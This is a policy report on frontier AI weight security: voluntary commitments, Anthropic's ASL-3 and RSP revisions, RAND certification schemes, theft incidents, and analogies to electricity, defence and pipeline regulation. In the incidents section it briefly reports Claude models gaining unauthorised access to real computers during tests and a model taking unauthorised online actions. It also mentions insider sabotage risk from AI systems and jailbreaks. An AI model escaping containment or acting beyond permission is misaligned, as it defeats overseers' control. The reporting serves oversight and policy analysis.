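In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The inquiry shows that the agency is willing to use its existing powers on frontier developers, and responding will cost the companies money whatever the outcome. But the inquiry may not cover how they store model weights, and the FTC had announced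 no finding against either company by early December.

A company can protect itself by promising less, as it can under California's SB 53. A court can test a promise such as "Two people must approve every copy of the weights", but "We take security seriously" is too vague to prove false. A cautious company will therefore prefer the vague statement unless a customer, a certificate or a disclosure law requires it to give details.

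### RAND's two opt-in schemes and the proposed standards body

Mitch and colleagues designed two schemes for frontier AI that draw on this record. Their federal scheme would extend FedRAMP to the developers themselves. The White House budget office could start it with a policy memo, followed by a change to procurement rules, so Congress wouldn't have to pass a law. An accredited assessor would audit the developer, and the authorisation might last two years. During that time the developer would have to report incidents, scan its systems and be reassessed after any major change to a model. The government could suspend the authorisation of a developer that didn't fix its problems.

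The required security would depend on the data that an agency gives the model. A model that handles personnel records would need the equivalent of RAND's SL1 to SL3. One that handles law enforcement or infrastructure data would need SL4, and one that handles Secret or Top Secret material would need SL5. This suits the scheme's main purpose of protecting the government's work from a sabotaged model, but it is less suited to preventing theft, because a thief gets the same model whatever an agency uses it for. A developer with the world's most capable model could therefore qualify at the lowest tier and leave its weights vulnerable to theft by a foreign state.

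The top tier has the opposite problem. As written, it is stricter than RAND's proposed mandate, but no one could meet SL5 when RAND defined it in 2024. The Pentagon signed its May 2026 agreements for classified networks without waiting for developers to reach that level. A buyer that badly wants a product will struggle to enforce a standard that no seller can meet, and is more likely to grant exceptions.

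In RAND's industry-run scheme, a consortium would write the standard, accredit auditors and publish a register of certified developers. Separate committees would handle certification and appeals. A member that failed an audit and didn't fix the problems would lose its certificate, and the consortium would publish the reasons. Mitch and colleagues suggest existing groups, such as the Frontier Model Forum, could grow into this role, though none is yet large enough.

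They doubt that the consortium could punish its members effectively. They think industry-run schemes in electricity and payment cards ultimately relied on government-authorised powers. That is clearly true of electricity, but the card networks get most of their power from private contracts. The AI consortium lacks an equivalent of Visa, a company that can cut off a member's income.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI in July 2026. Such a body could define good weight security and how auditors should test it, which would be useful under any legal arrangement. The PCI council has done roughly this for payment cards. But its standard would have had little effect if the card networks hadn't put it into their contracts, and INPO's grades mattered more because an insurer and a regulator took notice of them. No one can expect Hassabis's body to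 reduce theft without knowing who will act on a bad report. If only the developers who fund it will act, they will have to embarrass one another in public, and they may prefer to lower the standard.

### The developer that stays out

The main objection to all these schemes is that the developer most in need of the standard can refuse it. A careful company already has most of the required controls, while a careless one has to buy them all. If certification would cost the careful company $10 million and the careless one $90 million, and would bring either of them $50 million in new business, only the careful one will join. The register then looks impressive even though the least secure developer is as easy to attack as before.

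Government contracts probably can't close that gap alone. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four frontier developers were worth up to $200 million each, according to Vincent. That is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue, which could give up the contract rather than rebuild its data centres or delay a model. Mitch and colleagues argue that a strict purchasing standard could drive developers away and leave the government without the best AI, which gives officials a reason to keep the standard lenient.

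Supporters can reply that once most developers have a certificate, customers will ask why a holdout does not, and it may have to join or lose business. This pressure would work well where customers fear for their own data, but less well for protecting model weights, because the harm from a stolen model falls mostly on people who aren't the developer's customers.

A better answer is to attach the standard to something a developer can't do without. Shops needed to accept card payments, and nuclear operators needed insurance. Frontier developers need enormous numbers of chips, and many of them rent computing power from a few cloud companies. If chip and cloud suppliers made certification a condition of large contracts, nearly every American developer that depends on them would have to comply. But several of these suppliers also build frontier models, so they would be setting terms for their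 competitors, and a developer with its own data centres could still avoid the cloud companies' terms. A law would be needed to make the last developer join, unless a supplier was willing to turn away a very large customer.

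## What frontier developers have done under voluntary commitments

Frontier developers have strengthened some of their protections for model weights since they began making voluntary commitments in 2023. Anthropic has the clearest record, because it promised a particular security standard and announced in May 2025 that it had implemented it. In February 2026, however, it stopped promising to reach the next level regardless of what its rivals did. For most other companies, there is too little public evidence to tell whether a pledge changed anything.

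### What companies had disclosed by the end of 2024

By July 2024, 16 companies had made the White House commitments, with Apple the last to join. Researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what the companies themselves had published up to 31 December 2024 for evidence on each. Two people independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest with the whole team.

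Three of the indicators concern weight security. They cover whether a company discloses that it stores weights securely, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. Companies did worse on weight security than on any of the other seven commitments.

The researchers published their results twice, with different averages for weight security. The earlier version gives 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero. The later version, in conference proceedings, gives 22.9%, which should replace the earlier figure. The whole difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company whose score rose from zero to full marks. The later version still says 11 companies scored zero, but its revised scores show only ten.

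Palantir doesn't train frontier models, so the correction makes no difference to the companies with the most to steal. These are the scores of the six signatories that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body:

| Company | Secure storage | Insider-threat programme | Limited access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
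| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Google | No | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | No |

Together the six satisfied 8 of 18 indicators, or 44%. The other ten companies satisfied 3 of 30, all of them Palantir's.

A "no" means that the researchers found no public evidence of the practice. A company with excellent defences that disclosed nothing about them would score zero, and some secrecy is sensible because details about defences can help attackers. But each indicator was met by at least one company, and disclosing that an insider programme exists reveals little. The researchers reasonably conclude that most companies could have disclosed more without helping attackers.

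Some of the zeros provide almost no evidence about vulnerability to theft. The researchers scored Meta on Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone could download. Adobe, Salesforce and several other signatories don't compete at the frontier, and the researchers doubted the value of asking companies that largely don't develop models to secure weights.

There is also no score from before the pledges, so the exercise can't show improvement. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% across all 30 indicators, compared with about 45% for the eight that signed that September. The researchers suspect that the first group's business already suited the commitments better. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* noted that the US has no binding rules to ensure follow-through, though several people told the publication that the pledges were a good first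 step.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard

Anthropic's *Frontier model security* called for protecting frontier models at levels "far exceeding standard practices" for other commercial technology. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy then grouped its required safeguards into Anthropic's own AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Their numbering doesn't match that of RAND's levels. The policy required ASL-3 protections once a model could give serious help to someone making chemical or biological weapons.

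In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of the security controls it planned for ASL-3, many of which it said were already in place. No one would have permanent, high-privilege access to the model weights. To get temporary access, an employee would have to give a reason, use a hardware authentication device and get a colleague's approval. Researchers would get tools that let them work without direct access to the weights. Staff computers would run only approved software. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weight files to expose anyone who opened them, and to sweep its offices for listening devices.

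Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the capability threshold, though it hadn't established that it had. In its report on the new safeguards, Anthropic listed two-person authorisation and limits on outgoing bandwidth among the security improvements, and described the aim as protecting weights from non-state attackers. It expected the first implementation to be imperfect.

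Anthropic's record is the best evidence that a voluntary commitment improved weight security. The company named a standard in 2023, published a detailed plan a year later, and announced that it had put the standard into effect when its policy required it. Some of the controls address particular methods of theft, such as copying out a huge file or misusing one employee's credentials. A company with valuable weights would probably have adopted many of these controls anyway, but the policy set a deadline. The evidence is mostly Anthropic's own account of the controls it installed, which is weaker than a published penetration test.

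On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, eight days before activating it. The previous version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats the standard had to protect against. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. It counted as "sophisticated" any insider who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. ASL-3 still had to protect against employees who had no such access.

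According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the weapons risk behind ASL-3 depends on large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets around a model's refusals, was more likely to lead to this than theft. It judged that employees added little to the risk because few of them could steal a model. A second risk behind ASL-3, that AI systems would sabotage the company from within, doesn't require anyone to take the weights.

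One weakness in the argument about numbers is that a single employee who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded model. Anthropic couldn't undo that leak the way it could patch a jailbreak, though it may have been right that a leak was less likely. The commitment also looks less demanding because the company relaxed part of its standard just before having to meet it. Anthropic did publish the change, so outsiders could object.

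Critics also objected to Anthropic's treatment of its cloud providers. The company runs its models in data centres that belong to firms such as Google and Amazon, both of which build competing models. Whether ASL-3 covers a provider's senior staff who could get at the weights depends on whether they count as outsiders, whom Anthropic must stop, or insiders, whom the standard excludes. Critics argued that if they were outsiders, Anthropic was failing its own standard, and if they were insiders, the standard ignored its competitors' executives. One reply was that the standard covers a provider's employees who can physically reach the machines but are not authorised to access the weights.

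Another part of ASL-3 failed for almost a year without Anthropic noticing. The standard included classifiers, software that blocks dangerous requests about biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they didn't run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The lapse weakened protection against misuse and didn't expose the weights, but similar gaps could exist in Anthropic's weight security, even though the company had published its standard and was trying to follow it. Anthropic disclosed the failure in August 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026) from that month also has a section on weight security, among its measures for blocking harmful actions by its own models.

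### Version 3.0 and the retreat from SL4

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Previous versions required more capable models to meet an ASL-4 security standard, meant to protect against state-level attackers. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, equate this standard with RAND's SL4. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they explain that SL4 now appears only among Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. The company still promises to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do.

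Anthropic's old commitment was less firm than it looked, because Anthropic never clearly defined ASL-4. A footnote also allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund therefore describe the revision partly as a change of default, from promising strong safeguards unless rivals were careless to promising weaker ones unless rivals are careful or Anthropic has a clear lead.

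Anthropic's main reason is that if it alone paused to build expensive defences, the least careful companies might take the lead and Anthropic would lose influence over safety. It also found capability thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. Without clear evidence, Anthropic struggled to persuade governments and competitors to act with it. It considered defining the higher standards so that they would be easy to meet, but decided this would defeat their purpose.

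Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, has also defended it at length. According to Williams and Freund, he stresses how much effort ASL-3 took and says that standards such as SL5 aren't currently possible. He says the biggest change in the new version is the move away from an implied promise to pause. Williams and Freund also report the argument that a company has a reason not to admit that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so triggers a ruinously expensive safeguard. On this argument, removing the automatic consequence should make the company's risk assessments more honest.

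That argument has some force, but it counts against voluntary commitments generally. A promise that is easy to keep won't change a company's behaviour much, while one that is hard to keep gives the company a reason to reinterpret or withdraw it. If an outside body decided when a threshold had been crossed, the company would have less incentive to deny crossing it. Anthropic itself thinks its recommendations would work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers.

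Williams and Freund initially disliked version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy but later became more positive about it. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep, and they value the new Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments and cite Anthropic as an excuse. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing or investment for the Roadmap's safety goals. TheZvi is more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and sees "almost no meaningful commitments" left on decisions about releasing models.

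Nobody has to enforce Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, but under it the company had started two "moonshot" research projects by April 2026 on security against the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic redacts parts of the Roadmap's public version, partly to avoid telling attackers about current protections, so outsiders can see that the projects exist but can't judge how much they help.

### The threshold Anthropic reached in November 2026

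Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, but none of the revisions restored SL4 as a company commitment. Version 3.4, from July, was still the newest when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026.

Version 3.4 recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" at two capability thresholds, one for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons and one for AI that speeds up AI research enough to double the rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the research threshold. Anthropic based this on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress, and didn't think its newest released model had met the threshold by itself. METR, an independent evaluator, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)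 that the company's July models had already crossed their early-warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

By its own reasoning, Anthropic expects to need SL4, but it has not promised to reach it. Under version 2.2, a model at roughly this threshold would have required the ASL-4 standard unless Anthropic used its escape clause. Anthropic withdrew that requirement less than nine months before announcing that it had met the threshold.

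Two conditional promises remain. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will delay its own work until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk. If some competitors will soon have one, but all of them can make the same argument about their own work, Anthropic will match them, again delaying if necessary. Neither promise applies in the most likely situation, where a competitor is close behind and nobody can be sure how good its security is. Anthropic also promises to make "a significant effort" to match any better safeguard that a rival has adopted at similar cost, but only if it has strong evidence that the rival has done so, and companies keep much of their security secret.

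The policy also has no threshold for hacking ability. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) points this out and describes cyber risk as the main cause of changes in the risk report, including in its appendix on weight security. A model unusually good at breaking into computers would be worth stealing even if it couldn't help with biology or AI research.

Anthropic can still do more than it promises. In November 2026, it announced a six-week delay to the release of its latest model, with limits on employees' use of it in the meantime (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei said he might extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with "safety and security progress by January". Johnson's account is mostly about misuse and models that hack without permission, so weight security was at most one of several reasons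 for the delay. Anthropic could also have ended the delay at any time.

### Five company frameworks compared

Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's. The frameworks differ widely in how they treat the security of model weights. Companies revise these documents often, so each entry below gives the date of the version it describes.

| Developer and date | What it says about weight security | Attacker or RAND level |
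|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Keep at least ASL-3 protections; recommends more for the whole industry | Mostly non-state attackers now; SL4 recommended at higher thresholds |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Recommends a security level for each dangerous capability | SL2 for help with weapons or cyberattacks, up to SL4 for automating AI research |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Lists types of control for "High" capability models; halts development at "Critical" until it has set a standard | No RAND level |
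| Meta, February 2025 | Restrict access to a small group and protect against theft | No RAND level |
| xAI, August 2025 | States that its security is sufficient to prevent theft | A "motivated non-state actor" |

Google DeepMind's text was the easiest to test, because an outside team could compare the company's defences with a published level. But Google DeepMind presented the levels as recommendations and warned that they would protect society only if other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI's list included independent security audits, but the company also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. All three companies made their strongest security depend partly on their competitors, the problem that supporters of mandates expect.

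Meta's framework also let the company reject a security control because of its cost, since it promised to prevent theft of its most dangerous category of model only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". xAI made the strongest claim, that it could stop a motivated non-state attacker. That would put it near SL3, but its framework gave outsiders few details they could use to check the claim.

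The differences matter because thieves can choose which developer to target. If one company follows a recommendation of SL2 for a model that could help with cyberattacks, and another with an equally capable model tries to stop all non-state attackers, a criminal syndicate would attack the first.

### Estimates of the security levels reached

No outside auditor appears to have published a RAND security level (SL) for any frontier developer, so the available estimates are rough judgements. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by forecasters led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, puts its fictional leading American developer at about SL2 in early 2026, enough to stop only low-priority attacks by capable groups. This was an informed guess about a typical leading company, made without inspecting any company's servers.

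Anthropic's published standard allows a slightly better guess about that company's security level. ASL-3 is meant to stop most non-state attackers, and its limits on outgoing data resemble measures from the upper half of RAND's scale. But RAND's SL3 also requires protection against insiders who have access, and Anthropic excluded many of them from its standard in May 2025. If all the controls work, the company probably met much, but not all, of SL3. It may have gone further since, but it treats SL4 as an ambition for the industry, which suggests that it hadn't reached SL4 by early 2026.

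These estimates also go out of date as attackers improve. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers misuse of its models from December 2025 to August 2026, concludes that AI has closed much of the gap between individual criminals and well-resourced state operations. A lone attacker with a good model may now be able to do what RAND expected of a professional team in 2024. If so, a developer that has kept the same defences since then has become easier to steal from.

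### Thefts, insiders and breaches

The best-documented incidents involve several kinds of loss, and only one of those below put a company's model weights into circulation.

In January 2024 a copy of a Mistral model appeared online under another name. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The copy was a compressed version of an older model, so the damage was limited. The incident shows that weights can leak without anyone breaking into the developer's systems, so a standard that covers only the developer's own data centres is incomplete. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments four months later, so the leak did not breach them.

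Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers between 2022 and 2023. He pasted their contents into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google didn't discover those uploads until around the end of 2023. American prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. He took no model weights, and most of the copying came before the White House commitments. But the case shows that an insider with ordinary access could copy confidential files for months without being noticed, even at a company with Google's resources.

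A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details of employees' discussions about the company's technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The company told its staff about the breach that April, but the public didn't learn of it until July 2024. A count of public incidents at the end of 2023 would not have included the breach, although hundreds of people knew about it.

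In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI. The lawsuit shows that developers worry about employees who move to direct competitors as well as about foreign spies, though it doesn't prove what Li took. The usual legal remedies come after the copying, when a judge can order someone to return a file but can't be certain that no other copy exists.

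In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models. This method, called distillation, copies some of a model's abilities from its answers, so even perfect security for the model's weights wouldn't stop it. In 2024 Anthropic had dropped protection against distillation from its ASL-2 security standard, saying the models stored under that standard weren't yet dangerous enough to need it.

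In March 2026, Anthropic also accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in a software package meant for customers. The leak contained no model weights, and Anthropic blamed human error in preparing the release. The code would still have interested attackers, who could get it without breaching Anthropic's systems.

Several containment failures occurred in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers during tests. A misconfiguration had left an outside contractor's test environment connected to the internet when it should have been sealed off. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model that was deliberately given internet access took unauthorised actions online. Neither case involved the theft of weights, but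 the first is relevant because protecting weights from theft also depends on people correctly configuring the boundary between internal systems and the internet, and here that boundary failed without an attacker.

These cases can't show whether the pledges reduced theft. Several began before the pledges, some involved material the pledges didn't cover, and a developer that lost its weights to an intelligence service might not know. The cases are more useful for checking whether a standard addresses the ways companies have lost control of their material. A standard modelled on Anthropic's ASL-3 would have helped against Ding's uploads if its monitoring worked, but would have done much less to protect a copy held by a customer.

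### Why pledges can't take all the credit for changes since 2025

From 2025 onwards, developers were also preparing for binding laws. The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and companies knew that its security duties for the most capable models would start a year later. Anthropic promised the ASL-3 standard in 2023, before the EU settled the Act's final text, but activated it only three months before those duties began. The company needed adequate security for the European market with or without a pledge. Its detailed plan of October 2024 also came after the Act had passed, so neither the plan nor the activation can be attributed to the voluntary policy alone.

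Developers also had commercial reasons to improve security. Their models became more valuable, they won larger customers, and they sold more to governments that ask about security. If a company began requiring two-person approval in 2026, an outsider couldn't tell from the control alone whether its managers wanted to keep a promise, satisfy a regulator or win a contract.

Laws may also have weakened some pledges. California's law holds large developers to the security policies they publish, which gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic now keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, and it rewrote its voluntary policy the month after the law took effect. The company did not cite the law as a reason, and the problem of acting alone is enough to explain the change.

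Anthropic thinks that the companies' frameworks also helped shape the laws in California, New York and the EU, and so do Williams and Freund. If so, the early pledges may have done more for security by giving legislators something to copy than by binding the companies that made them.

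## What happened when industries moved from voluntary to mandatory rules, or back

Frontier developers have had binding security rules for too short a time to compare theft before and after. American electricity companies, defence contractors, pipeline operators and chemical plants have a longer history with such rules. All four first had rules that were voluntary or that nobody checked, and the government then tightened them. It has since loosened them for chemical plants and, in part, for defence contractors. In general, companies did more about security when someone outside decided what the rules covered and checked the results, though nobody has shown how many attacks this prevented.

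Before-and-after comparisons tend to make new rules look more effective than they are, because governments usually act just after a disaster. Suppose an industry has a 10% chance of a serious attack every year, and legislators impose rules after one happens. Even if the rules do nothing, there is a 59% chance that the next five years will pass without another attack, in which case many people will credit the rules. The disaster also frightens managers into spending more on security, with or without a law.

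### Electricity

In 1965 a power failure that began in Ontario left more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States without electricity. Mitch and colleagues explain that this led to the creation of NERC, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an industry body that oversaw voluntary standards for keeping the grid stable. Utilities are connected through the grid, so one careless company can black out its neighbours. But NERC couldn't punish a company that ignored the standards, and some companies didn't fully follow them. NERC itself asked Congress for stronger powers.

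Congress made reliability standards binding in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, mainly in response to a larger blackout on 14 August 2003. About 50 million people lost power after lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees and a software fault disabled the alarms in a utility's control room. American and Canadian investigators found that companies had broken several of NERC's voluntary rules, but found no evidence that a cyberattack had caused the blackout. The Act nevertheless included cybersecurity in the binding standards.

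Under the act, NERC writes the standards and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. FERC approved the first eight Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards in January 2008, and most companies had to comply by the end of 2009. The main protections applied only to computers that supported a company's "critical assets", meaning facilities whose loss or misuse would affect the reliability of the grid. Each company used its own method to decide which of its facilities were critical, and a company that found none avoided most of the requirements.

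In *Critical Cyber Asset Identification*, NERC's chief security officer, Assante (2009), told the industry how companies had used this freedom. In a survey covering the second half of 2008, only 31% of unaffiliated companies reported at least one critical asset. The figure was 29% for companies that owned or operated power plants and just under 63% for transmission line owners.

Some of these answers were probably right, since many small companies own nothing that matters much to the wider grid. But Assante suspected that other companies had started by assuming nothing was critical and then added items to the list. He suggested that companies instead assume everything was critical until they could show otherwise. He also thought companies were planning for equipment to fail one piece at a time, whereas an attacker could manipulate every device in one or more substations at once.

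In the *2009 FERC Cybersecurity Letter*, FERC's chairman, Wellinghoff (2009), warned Congress against reading too much into the 29%. The survey had counted a company with one small generator the same as a company with dozens of large ones. If the 29% owned most of the country's generating capacity, the gap was much smaller than it looked, though Wellinghoff still considered it serious.

He also explained why it would take a long time to fix. A standard needed two-thirds of the vote in an industry ballot before it could reach FERC, and drafters knew that a strict one might fail. FERC could send a weak standard back but couldn't rewrite it. The process typically took years, and NERC had never used its faster procedure.

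FERC had already ordered changes in January 2008. NERC proposed 17 uniform criteria for critical assets in February 2011, and FERC approved them in April 2012. FERC's *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2012) projected that the number of control centres classed as critical would rise from 425 to 553, or from about 57% to 74% of all control centres. Two power companies objected that the criteria relied on voltages and megawatts rather than a facility's actual importance. Utilities never had to apply this version because an improved one replaced it first. The replacement became enforceable in July 2016, more than seven years after Assante's letter.

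The projection is good evidence that many more control centres qualified for protection when uniform criteria replaced companies' own judgement, even though the standards were equally binding under both methods. It doesn't show whether those sites would have been harder for an attacker to enter.

The 2016 rules rate every relevant computer system as high, medium or low impact, so a company can no longer avoid them by declaring that none of its systems are critical. But most systems are rated low and have to meet fewer requirements. GAO's *Preparing for Evolving Cybersecurity Threats Facing the U.S. Electric Grid* (2019) pointed out that the threshold for full compliance was based on an analysis that did not consider a coordinated attack on many smaller sites.

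In March 2019, a minor attack hit sites of this kind, run by a solar and wind company in the western United States. Someone exploited a known flaw in the company's firewalls, which kept restarting. The control centre repeatedly lost contact with its generators for a few minutes at a time, but nobody lost power.

FERC addressed part of the gap seven years later. Its *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) requires companies to verify the identity of remote users of low-impact systems, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious traffic. Two members of the public objected that detecting an intruder achieves little unless the company must also respond. FERC declined to add that requirement to the new controls, partly because companies must already have plans for responding to incidents.

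Companies don't always follow binding rules. In January 2019 NERC fined a utility $10 million for 127 violations, a record according to E&E News' *Grid regulator hits utility with record $10M fine*. NERC kept the company's name secret, but the press identified it as Duke Energy, one of the largest utilities in the country. CIO Dive reports that Duke had disclosed most of the violations itself, and that they resulted from poor management oversight, inadequate training and weak internal controls. The violations aren't known to have caused a blackout, and it is unclear whether hackers ever got in.

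The fine was about 0.04% of Duke's 2018 revenue, so it was a weak deterrent on its own. But under a voluntary scheme, Duke might have had no reason to count its lapses, let alone report them.

FERC also audits some companies itself, in addition to the audits by NERC's regional bodies. According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, FERC audited eight companies between 2016 and 2018 and planned four audits a year after that. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) reports that most of the processes and procedures examined in the latest audits met the requirements, but some possible violations and security risks remained.

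Uniform criteria had greatly narrowed the room for judgement, but companies still added up their own generating capacity, and some still underrated their control centres. A centre that controls at least 1,500 megawatts of generation in one connected grid must meet the medium-impact rules. Auditors found companies that had left small generators, such as local solar sites, out of the total. In one kind of case, a company ran more than 500 small sites with a combined capacity above 1,700 megavolt-amperes, a unit similar to megawatts. FERC's staff had covered the counting rule in a 2017 report.

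FERC's audit reports don't show whether utilities are making fewer mistakes over time, because FERC audits only a few companies each year and chooses which lessons to publish. The 2025 report has three lessons, while an earlier report, covered in Akin Gump's *FERC Staff Provides “Lessons Learned” from Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard Audits* (2021), has 14 recommendations.

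The evidence on attacks is even weaker. Wellinghoff said in 2009 that FERC had no way of measuring whether the standards worked, and GAO found that the industry lacked good measures of whether cybersecurity spending made smart-grid systems more secure. No cyberattack is known to have caused a major American blackout before or after the standards became binding. Other things changed too. Utilities began receiving classified threat information through a voluntary government programme, and in December 2015 Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, which gave every utility a reason to take the threat seriously.

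### Defence contractors

Defence contractors had to follow a security rule before anyone regularly checked whether they did. The Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's purchasing rules, gave companies that handle sensitive but unclassified defence information until the end of 2017 to meet 110 NIST security requirements. Companies could avoid the requirements by not taking defence contracts, but a shipbuilder whose main customer was the Pentagon had little choice. Companies attested to their own compliance.

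Two events undermined confidence in this arrangement. In early 2018 Chinese government hackers stole 614 gigabytes of data from a Navy contractor, including plans for an anti-ship missile. In July 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general published an audit of a sample of contractors. Mitch and colleagues report that the auditors found missing multifactor authentication, inadequate management of known vulnerabilities and poor protection of sensitive information.

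These were basic failures, since multifactor login belongs to SL1 on RAND's scale. The sample was too small to show what share of all contractors fell short, and the auditors had no earlier audit for comparison. But the findings are strong evidence that companies were signing contracts that required controls they hadn't installed.

From late 2020, many contractors had to send the Pentagon a self-assessed score. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it doesn't meet, depending on the requirement's importance, so the lowest possible score is −203. Officials could use the scores to compare companies, but a self-assessment could be badly wrong, as MORSECORP's inflated score shows.

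The Pentagon's larger response was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The version it published in January 2020 would have required an outside assessment of every contractor. After complaints about the cost, the Pentagon announced a simpler version in November 2021, which let companies with less sensitive information assess themselves. It finished the main rule in October 2024 and began putting CMMC requirements into contracts in November 2025, at first mostly for self-assessments. The Pentagon planned to require outside assessments more widely from November 2026, but suspended that step in July.

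Seven years after the audit, most contractors still had no general duty to pass an outside check. CMMC can't yet show whether outside assessment works better than self-attestation, because the period that would have tested this barely began. Comparing the companies that had already obtained certificates with the rest would be misleading, since well-prepared companies had the most reason to apply early. The Pentagon appears to have published no figures on whether certified contractors lose less data.

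Any improvement since 2019 also has several possible causes. In 2021 the Justice Department began a campaign against contractors that lie about their cybersecurity. The National Security Agency offered contractors free services, such as blocking connections to known malicious websites. A company that installed multifactor login in 2022 might have been preparing for CMMC, worrying about a whistleblower or meeting the terms of an insurance policy.

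### Pipelines

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is responsible for pipeline security as well as airline passenger screening. For almost twenty years it relied on voluntary guidelines for pipelines, although it had the power to issue binding rules. It had little capacity to run even the voluntary programme. The Government Accountability Office found in December 2018 that TSA's pipeline security branch had shrunk from 14 staff in 2013 to one in 2014.

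The same review found that operators of at least 34 of the 100 most important pipeline systems had identified no critical facilities. NERC found a similar pattern among power companies in 2008, even though the electricity standards were mandatory and the pipeline guidelines were voluntary. Many companies in both industries, left to decide for themselves, concluded that they owned nothing critical. Making the standards mandatory did little to solve this problem until someone other than the companies set the criteria.

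On 7 May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide locked computers belonging to Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast. The attackers had entered the company's business network through an old remote-access account that required only a password. Colonial shut the pipeline as a precaution, and it stayed closed for five days while drivers queued for petrol. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. Before the attack, Colonial had postponed a voluntary TSA review of its cybersecurity.

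TSA issued its first binding directive 20 days later. The operators of about 100 critical pipelines had to report cyber incidents within 12 hours, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and compare their practices with the old guidelines. A second directive in July 2021 ordered them to install specific controls. TSA acted this quickly by using emergency powers that let it skip the usual public consultation. In electricity, FERC approved the first binding cyber standards almost two and a half years after the 2005 act.

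But TSA had to rewrite the second directive after a year. Operators complained that its detailed measures and deadlines were better suited to office computers than to the equipment that runs a pipeline. Updating a pipeline controller may require stopping the flow of fuel, and a faulty update could be dangerous.

The July 2022 version set outcomes instead. Operators had to separate their industrial systems from their business networks, control access, monitor for intruders and reduce the risk from outdated software. Each operator wrote a plan for doing this. Once TSA approved the plan, the operator had to follow it and regularly test its security measures. California's SB 53 also holds a company to its own document, but no official has to approve that document first.

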